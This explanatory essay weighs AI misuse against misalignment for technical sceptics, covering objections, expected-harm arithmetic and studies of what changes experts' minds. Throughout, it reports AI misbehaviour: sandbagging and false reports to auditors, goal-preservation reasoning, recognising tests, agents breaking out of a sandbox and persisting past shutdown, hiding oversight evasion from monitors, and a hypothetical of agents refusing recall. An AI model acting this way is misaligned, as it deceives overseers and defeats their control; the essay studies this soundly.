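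In 2025, Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reported that, in tests, GPT-5 sometimes gave auditors false measurements or did badly on purpose so that nobody would remove its abilities. It did this less often than o3, an earlier model. The goals that Apollo's researchers wrote into its instructions strongly affected how deceptive it was, so a sceptic can say that people supplied the drive to deceive.

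That reply works less well for Apollo's October 2026 report, *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*. GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned, unprompted, about how its actions during training would shape future models. It seemed to be protecting what it took to be its developers' goals. Apollo warns that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals.

The report shows that reasoning about protecting a goal can appear without anyone asking for it. It doesn't show that this is common, that the goals were harmful, or that the model would succeed. A model's written reasoning is also an imperfect guide to what causes its behaviour. Still, such reasoning has appeared, and engineers who say that AI has no drives are usually predicting that it won't appear at all.

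### "Testing will catch the faults"

Engineers trust a bridge because somebody calculated the loads and inspected the steel, not because its designer meant well. Software teams similarly run automated tests, release a new version to a few users first, and go back to the old version if the new one fails. By this reasoning, a misaligned system ought to misbehave in small ways long before anyone puts it in charge of something important, which gives its developers chances to fix it.

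One weakness in this argument, familiar to programmers, is that tests cover only the situations somebody thought to include. The agent in the CoinRun game passed every test until researchers moved the coin. A less familiar weakness is that a capable system may recognise when it is being tested. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected an emissions test and reduced pollution only during the test. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, but training might produce similar behaviour in an AI without anyone intending it.

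Some evidence suggests that this is already a practical problem. OpenAI reports that, after training focused on capabilities, some models reasoned so elaborately about how people were testing or scoring them that researchers had difficulty telling whether a model thought it was in a safety test. A good result is then hard to interpret, because the model may be safe or may have worked out which answer the testers wanted. It can also guess wrongly and behave badly because it thinks the test rewards bad behaviour.

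Companies in other industries support safety claims with a *safety case*, a structured argument based on evidence. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* takes this as a goal but acknowledges that such arguments are hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because complex new behaviour emerges at each level of AI capability. An engineer can use what is known about weaker beams to test a stronger one, but results from one generation of AI models may be much less useful for assessing the next.

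The July break-in supports both sides. It happened during a test, so the testing created the danger. But small failures came first, as the objection predicts. In late May, one OpenAI team had noticed cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board. The leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know how significant these findings were, and the tests resumed.

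OpenAI's later experiments also support the engineers' view. In the same hacking test, adding the instructions and software that surround the public version of ChatGPT could reduce the tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI thinks its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may benefit from hindsight, because OpenAI improved its monitoring by studying this incident. Even so, ordinary precautions would probably have prevented most of the damage.

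### "We can always switch it off"

An AI model runs on computers that somebody owns, and unlike a virus or a nuclear reaction, it stops when those computers lose power. The objection that someone could switch off a misaligned model may be the most natural one for an engineer, since restarting a misbehaving system is often the first thing to try.

To shut down a model, somebody has to notice the problem, decide to act and have a working switch. In the September incident, according to TechSpot, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours before somebody stopped it by hand.

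A doubter can point out that somebody did stop the model, and nothing in TechSpot's account suggests that the model had interfered with the switch. The failure was an ordinary engineering fault, and OpenAI responded with an engineering fix. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The system is also designed to stop the output if the system breaks down.

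The 35 seconds are counted from when somebody decides to act, and in July reaching that decision was the slow part. Agents had shared credentials for Hugging Face accounts by 10 July, but OpenAI's alert came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had publicly reported an attack by an unknown culprit. The switch was available the whole time, but nobody at OpenAI knew there was a reason to use it.

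An AI is also harder to switch off if it has copied itself elsewhere or if people depend on it. A hospital that relies on an AI to schedule operations can't turn it off without disruption, so its managers might hesitate if a warning were ambiguous. In July the agents ran code on another company's servers, but moving a whole model there and finding enough computing power to run it would have been much harder. No event of 2026 has shown people trying and failing to turn an AI off permanently.

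### "Advanced AI is too far away"

For a long time the main objection was that general AI was too far off to worry about. In 2015 the computer scientist Andrew Ng compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In a survey that Grace (2017) describes, 74 machine learning researchers explained what they thought people who worried about AI had misunderstood. Grace read the most common answers as expressing the view that AI could do a few impressive things but often failed at slight variations on them, and that nobody knew how to make it general. On this view, even building an AI that could live successfully as a rat seemed wildly ambitious.

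People can hold this objection and still expect advanced AI. Three quarters of Gates's interviewees expected it eventually, but many of them thought it would take 50 to 200 years. Someone with that view can argue that safety work should wait until somebody knows what the machine will look like, just as air traffic control had to wait for aeroplanes.

Grace suspected that researchers and safety advocates were partly talking past each other. Researchers assumed that nobody should worry about something decades away, so they thought anyone who was worried must expect it soon. Some advocates agreed that it was far off but thought it was worth preparing for anyway.

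Progress has weakened the objection since then. The agents in the July 2026 break-in found previously unknown security flaws and combined them to get from one company's network into another's. In February 2026, the International AI Safety Report still judged that AI systems lacked the abilities needed for loss of control. In August, after the break-in, OpenAI wrote that loss-of-control incidents are possible with today's models. "Loss of control" may not mean the same thing in both statements, but someone who dismissed misalignment in 2017 because AI couldn't do such things now needs another reason.

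Disempowering humanity is much harder than breaking into a company, and people can reasonably disagree about how long it will take AI to become capable of it, if it ever does. This objection explains better than most why people rank misuse higher, because criminals can already do harm with current AI.

### "It comes from science fiction"

Field asked experts for the top misconception about catastrophic risk from AI. One named the belief that AGI would become conscious and try to eliminate humans, "like many movies". Another wrote that the most pressing current risk was not evil AI but "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways", which is close to saying outright that misuse matters more.

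Comparing AI misalignment to films can be a serious argument as well as a sneer. Screenwriters choose stories with a villain and a fight because they are exciting, so a danger that people know mainly from films may seem more likely than it is. An engineer might fairly ask how much of the concern would remain if nobody had ever seen *The Terminator*.

But submarines and space travel also appeared in fiction before they existed, so an idea's origin in fiction doesn't settle whether it is true. The case for misalignment also doesn't depend on the conscious, murderous machines that the respondent rejected. An AI that pursues a badly chosen goal can be dangerous without being conscious or hating anyone. Field suggests that technical people may know a caricature of the argument better than the research. This seems plausible, but the survey didn't test it.

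The software developer Willison called the July break-in "science fiction that happened". A secret model escaped from a sealed environment, as one might in a film, but the agents had set out to pass an exam. People who expect misalignment to resemble a film may not recognise it in a case of cheating.

### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have made the most thorough case for something like the tool view. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they reject treating AI as a separate species that will soon act with superhuman intelligence, an idea very close to Field's description of the agent view. They don't use "normal" to mean unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

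Narayanan and Kapoor begin with the difference between inventing a technology and using it. Factories needed decades to benefit from electric motors, because owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly for similar reasons, especially in areas where mistakes are dangerous. Slow adoption would give people time to find faults before much depends on the technology.

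Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish intelligence from power. They argue that a very capable system can do great harm only if it has access to money, machines or networks, and that people decide how much access to give it. In the standard thought experiment, an AI told to make paperclips turns the whole world into paperclips. They reply that a system so bad at understanding instructions would fail at small jobs first, and nobody would then trust it with large ones. They accept that an AI might behave well in tests and badly afterwards, but regard this as an engineering problem for developers to work on before and after release.

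Engineers already have many ways to control systems that might fail. They can give a program only the access it needs, add circuit breakers that stop it when something looks wrong, and keep records for later inspection. None of these requires solving alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore regard catastrophic misalignment as a speculative risk and misuse as a practical one. They want most defences against misuse to sit outside the model, because a model can't distinguish a salesman's request for a persuasive email from a fraudster's.

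The events of 2026 fit parts of this argument well. Better isolation and monitoring would probably have prevented the July break-in, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* relies largely on such measures, including sealed environments for research models and close monitoring of models that staff use. On this account, the break-in shows that a company skipped precautions every security engineer would recommend.

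The same facts are a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, which assumes that people will withhold power from AI systems that haven't proved reliable. In July the agents found flaws that OpenAI and its suppliers didn't know about, and used them to reach the internet and Hugging Face, though nobody at OpenAI had decided to give them access. If capable systems can get access that people meant to withhold, slow adoption by hospitals and banks gives less protection than it seems to.

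The disagreement is largely about whether controls will improve faster than the systems they are meant to contain. An engineer who knows how much safer aircraft became after each crash may expect that they will. Someone in computer security has less reason to expect this, because attackers keep finding flaws after decades of effort. Neither kind of experience involves a system that might understand the controls better than its operators do.

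### Did the incidents change anyone's mind?

No published poll appears to compare technical people's answers to the same question about misalignment before and after July 2026. Field's survey, Gates's interviews and the survey of national security specialists all ended before OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in, and the September Quinnipiac poll covered the general public.

Technical people disagreed about the incident at the time. Joshua Saxe, a security specialist who used to work on AI at Meta, told Stokel-Walker that it would look in retrospect like "an inflection point in AI safety", and that the topic was no longer academic. Woodward saw a program that had done what people asked. Both men knew a great deal about software, so their comments show that the incident could support either reading. But journalists chose them for interviews, so we can't infer how many engineers accept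 each one.

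## Is it a mistake to rank misuse first?

Ranking misuse first is right for the harm AI does today and defensible for the next few years. It is much harder to defend as a ranking of which risk could do the most damage overall, because that depends on the probability of a disaster that has never happened, and well-informed people's estimates of that probability differ by a factor of a hundred or more. Surveys in which misuse ranks first rarely show whether respondents were judging present harm, harm over the next few years, or the most damage each risk could do overall.

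### The case for misuse

AI misuse already harms people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* documents AI-enabled scams, blackmail and non-consensual sexual images, and finds that criminals and state-linked attackers use general-purpose AI in cyber operations. The evidence for risks that depend on future abilities comes from modelling, laboratory studies and theory. An engineer who trusts measured failures more than predicted ones will put misuse first. But there is little systematic data on how common or severe AI-enabled crime is, and the report covers only evidence published before December 2025.

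Dangerous misuse also requires less capable AI than a takeover does. A misaligned system would have to evade its overseers, carry out a long plan and survive attempts to stop it. A criminal can use a much weaker system for one difficult step and do the rest without AI. *Loss of Alignment is not the High-Order Bit for AI Risk*, a 2022 essay, concludes that humanity will have to survive deliberate misuse before it faces catastrophic misalignment.

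The essay responds to the Future Fund, a charitable foundation that had put the chance of a misalignment catastrophe at 15% if AGI arrived by 2070. It objects that this figure assumes people get through the misuse stage. The objection is fair, but it barely changes the figure unless misuse is likely to end humanity or halt AI development. If there is a 95% chance that misuse does neither, the 15% falls only to about 14%. The essay's better argument is that defences against misuse would also help against misalignment.

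Narayanan and Kapoor expect most uses of AI to spread slowly. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they make an exception for attackers, who don't have to retrain staff or satisfy regulators. Narayanan and Kapoor would respond mainly by helping schools, hospitals and power grids find and fix their weaknesses, rather than by restricting AI models.

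*AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, calls catastrophic misalignment "by far" the most speculative of the risks it discusses. It uses "speculative" to mean that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. It compares the risk to an asteroid that astronomers gave a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032. The asteroid either was or wasn't on course to hit, and further measurements settled the question. Nuclear war is different, because no measurement today would reveal whether it will happen.

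This comparison doesn't show that misalignment deserves a low rank. A 2% chance of an impact was a good reason to keep measuring. Narayanan and Kapoor also agree only partly with people who put misuse first. They leave military AI out of their analysis, and they think that if AI is a normal technology, inequality, surveillance and the concentration of power are far more important than any of the catastrophic risks.

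### Harm from an AI that obeys

Even if alignment were solved, people could still use AI to do harm. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) imagines a doomsday cult asking an artificial superintelligence (ASI) with no goals of its own to design a deadly virus and help release it. A real group of this kind, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, had more than 10,000 recruits, made the nerve gas sarin, and attacked people with it in the 1990s.

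A company can train its model to refuse such a request, but that helps little if somebody else can build or modify one that complies. Nielsen cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that it cost only a few hundred dollars to make an openly available model far more helpful for producing pandemic agents. Nielsen thinks many people dismiss existential risk because they find rogue AI implausible. If so, they have overlooked misuse, which gives even an engineer who rejects every argument about misalignment a reason to think AI might end humanity.

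The computer scientist Boaz Barak assumes in *Machines of Faithful Obedience* that researchers can solve alignment, but he still worries about arms races and surveillance states. Obedience is part of the problem. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov reported a warning of incoming American missiles as a false alarm. An AI that strictly followed procedure might have reported an attack. Governments have little reason to buy AI that would disobey like Petrov or leak like Edward Snowden.

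*Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) uses the term "bad principal problem" for the risk of an AI obeying someone harmful. The principal is whoever the AI is aligned with.

### The case for misalignment

Misalignment might be impossible to undo. After a fraud or a cyberattack, people can catch the culprit and repair the damage, but if AI permanently took control from humanity, nobody could repair the damage. Holden Karnofsky, in his Cold Takes post *How to make the best of the most important century?*, ranks a future under misaligned AI as the worst of four broad outcomes, worse than a violent scramble between countries with advanced technology.

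Misuse could be irreversible too. Karnofsky thinks advanced technology might let one ruler stay in power forever, and accepts that this could be worse than misaligned AI if the ruler deliberately caused suffering. Irreversibility is therefore a good reason to rank misalignment above fraud, but a weaker reason to rank it above the worst kinds of misuse.

Good intentions also don't protect against misalignment. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that the operators of a misaligned AGI can't reliably make it do what they want. A well-meaning hospital would be no safer with such a system than a terrorist group would. If the system is instead aligned but its user is malicious, giving it to someone else solves the problem.

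Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung add that society has more ways to prevent misuse than misalignment, since it can influence people's motives, limit their access and monitor what they do. If a sufficiently powerful AI with the wrong goal suddenly took control, institutions could do little about it. Even someone who expects misuse to cause more harm this decade therefore has a reason to work on misalignment early.

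The argument assumes an AI capable of overpowering humanity, which many doubters don't expect. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung offer an analogy for people unconvinced by predictions about what such an AI would want. If superintelligent aliens with unpredictable goals were on their way to Earth, few people would be comfortable waiting to find out whether they were peaceful. A doubter can reply that engineers can test an AI and decide what it can access, whereas nobody can test aliens before they land. The strength of the analogy therefore depends on how good the reasons are for thinking that tests and access controls will fail.

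### Can the psychology settle it?

Some people argue that misalignment ranks low because most people misunderstand it. Karnofsky thinks people get more excited about good guys beating bad guys than about avoiding a disaster caused by sloppy design, and that misaligned AI makes them think of *The Terminator*. This may be true, but there is only weak evidence that technical doubters don't know the arguments.

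There is a similar explanation for high concern. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and that some people in AI safety give high estimates of doom to show their commitment. Both explanations could be correct without showing whether misalignment is dangerous.

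People who know the arguments well don't agree either. Karnofsky cites an informal survey sent to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk. Some respondents gave less than a 5% chance that alignment problems would drastically reduce the value of the future, some gave more than 95%, and others gave almost everything in between.

### An illustration with invented numbers

A risk can be much less likely than another and still have a larger expected harm, which is its probability multiplied by the damage it would do. The numbers below are invented, cover the next 20 years and count only deaths.

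| Event | Chance | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| People use AI in an attack that kills millions | 20% | 10 million | 2 million |
| A misaligned AI causes human extinction | 1% | 8 billion | 80 million |
| People use AI in an attack that causes human extinction | 0.5% | 8 billion | 40 million |

The attack in the first row is 20 times as likely as the misalignment catastrophe but has one fortieth of the expected deaths. A misuse disaster could therefore be far more likely and still matter less. Misalignment has more expected deaths than this attack alone unless its probability is below 0.025%, or one in 4,000.

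The third row makes the comparison fairer by including extinction-level attacks as well as ordinary misuse. Comparing only ordinary misuse with the worst possible misalignment almost guarantees that misalignment ranks first. With both kinds of attack included, the expected deaths from misuse are 42 million. If the chance of an extinction-level attack were 1% instead of 0.5%, they would be 82 million, and misuse would rank above misalignment. The order depends almost entirely on two small probabilities that nobody has measured.

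### Objections to the arithmetic

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody has a sound way to estimate the probability that AI will cause human extinction. Insurers can predict car accidents from past accidents, but no past event closely resembles extinction caused by AI. Astronomers can calculate the risk from asteroids because they understand the physics, but there is no comparable theory of how AI and society will develop. Estimates therefore rest on people's judgement. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median skilled forecaster gave 0.38%. The highest quarter of the experts' estimates were at least 100 times the lowest quarter of the forecasters', even after the two groups had spent months trying to persuade each other.

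A good track record on other questions is weak evidence that someone can estimate very small risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take roughly a hundred million forecasts to be confident that the other is better. Someone could therefore be excellent at predicting elections and still say 1% when the true risk is one in a million.

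This objection doesn't favour misuse in particular, because the probability of an AI-assisted attack that kills everyone is just as hard to estimate. One reader of the essay also replied that uncertainty applies to both sides, so it can't justify confidence that restricting AI development would do more harm than good. The absence of deaths from misalignment so far is also poor evidence. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal points out that extrapolating from AI deaths to date would probably give a tiny risk of extinction, but that estimate would describe current AI rather than the future systems people worry about.

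Another objection is that tiny chances of enormous losses can outweigh almost everything else in the calculation. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a very small chance of an eternity in hell is enough reason to believe in God. A one-in-a-million risk of extinction amounts to 8,000 expected deaths if we count only the 8 billion people alive today. If we also count a quadrillion people who might otherwise live in the future, the expected loss is a billion lives.

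That objection has little force against a 1% risk, since people insure their houses against fires that are less likely than that. It also applies to extinction by any cause. Counting future people makes extinction worse than a disaster that humanity survives, but it doesn't make extinction by misaligned AI worse than extinction by an engineered virus. Narayanan and Kapoor make a stronger point about policy, which is that a 1% risk to billions of people could seem to justify stopping AI development, so the figure should rest on more than a guess.

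The sum also measures each risk as a whole, while one person can usually change only a small part of it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a team of engineers could cut either the chance of the first attack in the table by a hundredth of its value or the risk from misalignment by a ten-thousandth. The first would prevent 20,000 expected deaths and the second 8,000. The team should then work on misuse, even though misalignment is the larger risk in the table.

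80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* makes five main claims in its case for working on misalignment. Four are about the danger: people will probably build AIs with long-term goals, those AIs may seek power, they could succeed, and people might build them without enough safeguards. The fifth is that the problem is "tractable and neglected", meaning extra work can make progress and too few people are doing it. Someone, perhaps a security engineer with years of experience protecting hospitals, could accept the first four claims and still do more good by working on misuse.

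### When misuse and misalignment combine

Suppose an army orders AI agents to disable an enemy's radar for one night and to leave civilian systems alone. The agents go through the regional power grid because it is the quickest way in, and they black out two hospitals. When an officer calls off the operation, some agents keep working because training rewarded them for persisting with difficult tasks. The attack was deliberate, but nobody wanted the blackout or the agents' refusal to stop.

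To someone who opposes the war, this is both misuse and misalignment. The hospitals would have kept their power if the army hadn't attacked, or if the agents had followed their orders. The agents persisted in a similar way to OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face attack.

Partly successful alignment could make such cases more common. An AI that constantly misbehaves will probably never be deployed, while one that nearly always behaves well may end up running part of an army or a power grid. Barak worries more about this "uncanny valley" than about total failure. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* describes a similar "dangerous valley", in which a system is safe enough for its developer to profit from releasing it but not safe enough for society to benefit. The two thresholds differ because people other than the developer bear much of the harm if something goes wrong.

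One reader told Barak that the problem could be worse, because competition might lead companies to release systems they had already caught trying to escape or sabotage research. Barak answered that for years many software companies did just enough to avoid looking obviously insecure, and that it took huge scandals before Microsoft made security its top priority. Barak hopes AI companies won't wait for disasters of their own.

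People could also cause a loss of control on purpose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that someone might direct an AI to undermine human control, either out of malice or because they believe humans shouldn't control it. As people become emotionally attached to AI systems, some may try to free them for ethical reasons.

Other cases don't fit either category well. In *Misalignment and misuse*, Grace (2020) describes AI that gives a group of people what they want by using up resources that belong to others or to future generations. The AI does what its users ask, and they may not want anyone to suffer. In his talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, Richard Ngo proposes dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment.

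The overlap is a good reason to be less confident in any ranking, but the distinction still helps people choose a remedy. A hostile owner can still misuse a model after it has been retrained, and limiting who can use a model won't change the goals it learned in training. Some measures work against both misuse and misalignment. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest easing the race between developers, requiring outside risk assessments before release and making companies liable for harm. Narayanan and Kapoor want stronger cybersecurity and better-protected infrastructure to guard against both risks. People can therefore support much of the same work without agreeing on which risk to rank first.

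### What evidence should move a fair-minded engineer?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives three conditions for a severe loss of control: the AI has the necessary abilities, it tends to use them harmfully, and people deploy it with enough access to do damage. An engineer can ask whether new evidence makes any of these more likely.

The report found that AI lacked the ability to operate on its own for long enough yet. Seven months after the report's evidence cutoff, hundreds of OpenAI agents kept up an attack for six days. The agents worked as a group, and people eventually stopped them, but an engineer who had relied on the report's finding should now worry more about misalignment than before.

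In one of the report's laboratory examples, models disabled simulated oversight after researchers told them to achieve a goal "at all costs". Similar behaviour in ordinary use, without such an instruction, would be much stronger evidence of a harmful tendency, as would behaviour that came back after developers had trained a model to stop it. Penalising models for evading oversight has reduced the problem without eliminating it, and has sometimes taught them to hide the evasion from the monitor.

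The report found early signs that more capable systems are more likely to exploit flaws in their training. If unwanted behaviour instead became rarer over several generations of increasingly capable models, including in tests the models couldn't recognise as tests, an engineer should worry less about misalignment. The engineer should also worry less if developers could usually predict, before training, which unwanted behaviours would appear.

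Concern about catastrophic misuse should rise if controlled studies find that AI helps novices get much closer to making a biological weapon, or if investigators show that a deadly attack would have failed without AI. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models as a precaution because their tests couldn't rule out meaningful help to novices, but this didn't show that the models could provide such help. Concern should fall if defenders are fixing security flaws faster than attackers can use them.

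Some of the most visible evidence should barely change how an engineer ranks the two risks. A rise in AI scams shows that misuse is common, which nobody disputes, but it is almost no evidence of whether misuse could kill millions. A chatbot that threatens to blackmail a user is misaligned in a minor sense, but the report says it is unclear whether such incidents foreshadow anything worse.

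## What changes technical people's minds about misalignment?

Nobody has found an argument that reliably makes technical people more worried about misalignment. AI experts who read a short passage about AI risk hardly changed their views. Longer talks and conversations seem to change people's views more, especially among newcomers, but the people in those studies had chosen to take part.

None of the experiments asked people to rank misalignment against misuse. Most measured how likely people think an AI catastrophe is. Misuse could also cause a catastrophe, so a participant could become more worried and still rank misuse first.

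### Four readings for AI experts

Field randomly gave each AI expert one of four short readings, which took less than five minutes:

- an excerpt from *Of Myths and Moonshine* by Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, which summarises the worries about alignment
- an excerpt from Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an influential warning that is mostly about other technologies
- an excerpt from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which describes a vivid near-future scenario
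- a WIRED article about blocking malicious uses of AI, which mentions neither AGI nor existential risk and served as the comparison

The experts rated nine statements before and after reading. Afterwards they agreed slightly less that catastrophic risks are overstated, and slightly more that technical researchers should be concerned about them. The changes were small enough to be due to chance. The dramatic scenario had about the same effect as the WIRED article.

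Field thinks experts may hold settled worldviews and react defensively to challenges. That could be right, but the experiment was too small to show it. Only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 per text, so only a large difference between the texts would have been detectable. The comparison article was also about misuse, so it was a poor neutral baseline for how people weigh misuse against misalignment.

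The experts found Russell's excerpt the most convincing. Asked what was wrong with what they had read, one complained of "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Others objected to extrapolating trends, and one pointed out that transistors that kept shrinking on trend would end up smaller than physics allows. Someone with this objection needs a reason to expect the trend to continue, which a more alarming scenario doesn't provide.

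### What machine learning researchers like to read

Vael Gates, who interviewed 97 AI researchers in 2022, also helped test which introductions to AI safety such researchers prefer. For *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling*, about 28 researchers who had published at major machine learning conferences rated eight essays and talks on how much they liked each one, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

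Jacob Steinhardt's *More Is Different for AI* came first. As Field quotes it, the series contrasts an engineering approach, which starts from problems in existing systems, with a philosophical approach to what very advanced systems would be like. A talk by Gates and an essay by Sam Bowman came next, and Joe Carlsmith's talk on existential risk from power-seeking AI came last. In their comments, researchers asked for empirical evidence and disliked philosophy, speculation and an emphasis on fear.

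The ratings show how much readers liked each text, but not whether it changed their view of the risk. One reader of the results noticed that the two pieces most direct about existential risk were among the least popular, so a text might score well by avoiding the claim its readers doubt. A text's rank also depends on which others it is compared with. The same Russell essay came about halfway down this list but first among Field's four.

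### Arguments with and without replies

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes an informal test on the American public. Participants estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one argument, and estimated again. The arguments come from AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*. One is that people will build highly competent AI agents without working out how to give them goals compatible with human welfare, so AI will mostly control the future. As a check, some participants instead read a dummy argument that AI might contribute a lot to music production.

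In the main round of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% kept it the same. The average rose by about 1.3%. Participants rated the music argument the third most compelling of the eleven, although it gave no reason to fear anything. Ratings of how convincing a text is, including those from Field's experts, may therefore be a poor guide to how good its argument is.

Arguments about ordinary human processes getting out of control, including one about catastrophic tools, raised estimates the most. Arguments about dangerous new agents, which are closer to misalignment, were less effective, and the argument from expert opinion was the least effective. It included expert estimates of the chance of extinction, such as 5%, whereas participants' own estimates averaged 24%, so one reader suggested that the expert figure had led participants to lower theirs. An engineer who starts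 at zero might raise their estimate instead.

In an earlier round, when AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 kept theirs the same. Engineers usually hear objections from colleagues soon after hearing an argument, so an effect that depends on leaving objections out may not last long.

### An evening at Harvard

In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares spoke for 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments collected beforehand, before the audience asked questions.

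*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports anonymous polls taken at the start and end of the event. Attendees estimated how likely AI was to cause extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment if companies could develop it largely unimpeded, choosing from seven ranges such as 40–60%. Among the 89 who answered both times, the mean estimate, calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 stayed in the same range.

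| How much they had heard before | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Mean change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

(One more person had heard nothing.) The fall among experts comes from two people, so it could easily be chance. The overall pattern, that people who already knew more moved less, is much harder to explain by chance.

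The audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book with an alarming title. Before Soares spoke, the median attendee was already in the 40–60% range, whereas the median AI researcher in the 2023 AI Impacts survey answered 5% to a similar question. Even attendees who knew little about the arguments were initially about as worried as the others. The study shows that people who already find the danger plausible can become more worried. An engineer who thinks AI is just a tool probably would not have attended, and nobody knows how the talk would have affected them.

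The study had no comparison group, and people may have felt pressure to give a higher number after hearing an argument for it. Forty people answered only the first poll. If some of them left because they were unimpressed, the matched results overstate the effect. Soares was the speaker and also co-wrote the study.

Twenty-three of the 89 people worked in scientific fields outside academia, so they are the group closest to technically literate non-specialists. Kestin and Soares don't report this group's results separately.

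### Conversations with researchers

Gates's interviews give the only evidence here of effects lasting for months. *Draft quantitative analysis of interviews with 97 AI researchers* (Shermohammed and Gates, 2023) reports that, in a follow-up five to six months later, 51% said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. During the interviews, 24 of the 58 people Gates asked said they had changed their mind about something.

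These researchers hadn't signed up for a discussion of AI safety, because the invitation didn't mention it. Gates acknowledges that few people replied, which biased the sample towards friendly people. Gates also tended not to ask people who seemed frustrated whether they had changed their minds, so the figure of 24 out of 58 is probably too high for the whole group. A "lasting effect" could range from remembering a new idea to changing research plans, and it doesn't necessarily mean more worry about misalignment.

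According to *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, the interviews may have had more lasting effects on people new to AI safety, though the evidence is weak. If so, this matches the pattern at Harvard. Both formats also let people raise their own objections, unlike a five-minute reading.

### Which objection does the doubter have?

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. For Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, researchers asked 1,101 Americans for their view and sorted the reasons of the 342 who disagreed. These were the main ones:

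- other problems matter more (36%)
- AI won't cause extinction (23.4%)
- AI isn't a threat yet (21.6%)
- people will control AI (8.8%)
- AI brings benefits (8.8%)
- AI isn't capable of such harm, for instance because it isn't conscious (5.0%)

Most of these people would learn little from a lecture on why AI might resist control, because their objection wasn't about control. Someone who considers climate change more urgent needs to hear why we shouldn't postpone work on AI. Engineers may have different reasons. The AI researchers Gates interviewed talked more about testing, oversight and the choice of objectives.

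The statement's wording also caused some of the disagreement. Many people objected to the comparison with nuclear war, including one who wrote, "It's not nuclear war bad". Others ranked misuse first. One saw more danger in governments using AI on their own people than in a rogue AI. Rethink Priorities warns that people may not know their real reasons, so answering their stated objections might not change their minds.

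### Teaching the concepts first

Field recommends explaining the basic concepts before arguing about catastrophe. The four readings didn't test this advice, because none introduced the concepts step by step. The Harvard results give it some indirect support, since newcomers changed their estimates the most. An explanation could also correct the factual mistakes behind some doubts, such as one Rethink Priorities respondent's belief that AI will "only do as programed". A short answer to that belief is the CoinRun experiment, in which an agent learned a goal that nobody programmed.

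Shermohammed and Gates advise explaining how the risks from advanced AI differ from those posed by bad actors. Otherwise, listeners can mistake a story about misalignment for one about misuse.

Teaching the concepts can backfire if it sounds like philosophy, which machine learning researchers disliked, or if it treats every doubter as ignorant. Many doubters have heard the argument and reject it because they trust testing. Learning more may also make an engineer less worried, since a small change to the training levels greatly reduced the problem in CoinRun.

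### Showing failures that have happened

Some of Gates's sceptical interviewees wanted to see real failures. The break-ins of 2026 are examples, but no experiment has tested whether reading about them changes engineers' minds.

Seeing AI agents fail at work doesn't seem to be enough to change technical people's minds about misalignment. Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers who build AI agents, a group close to technically literate non-specialists, for *The Perils of Agency*. One developer's agent had tried to find and delete a computer's root folder, which holds all its files. Another developer said that agents can break their rules, so the constraints "are not really constraints". But the developers mostly treated such problems as risks to the product. They prioritized failures that could hurt performance, drive away users or break regulations, and paid less attention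 to wider harms such as job losses.

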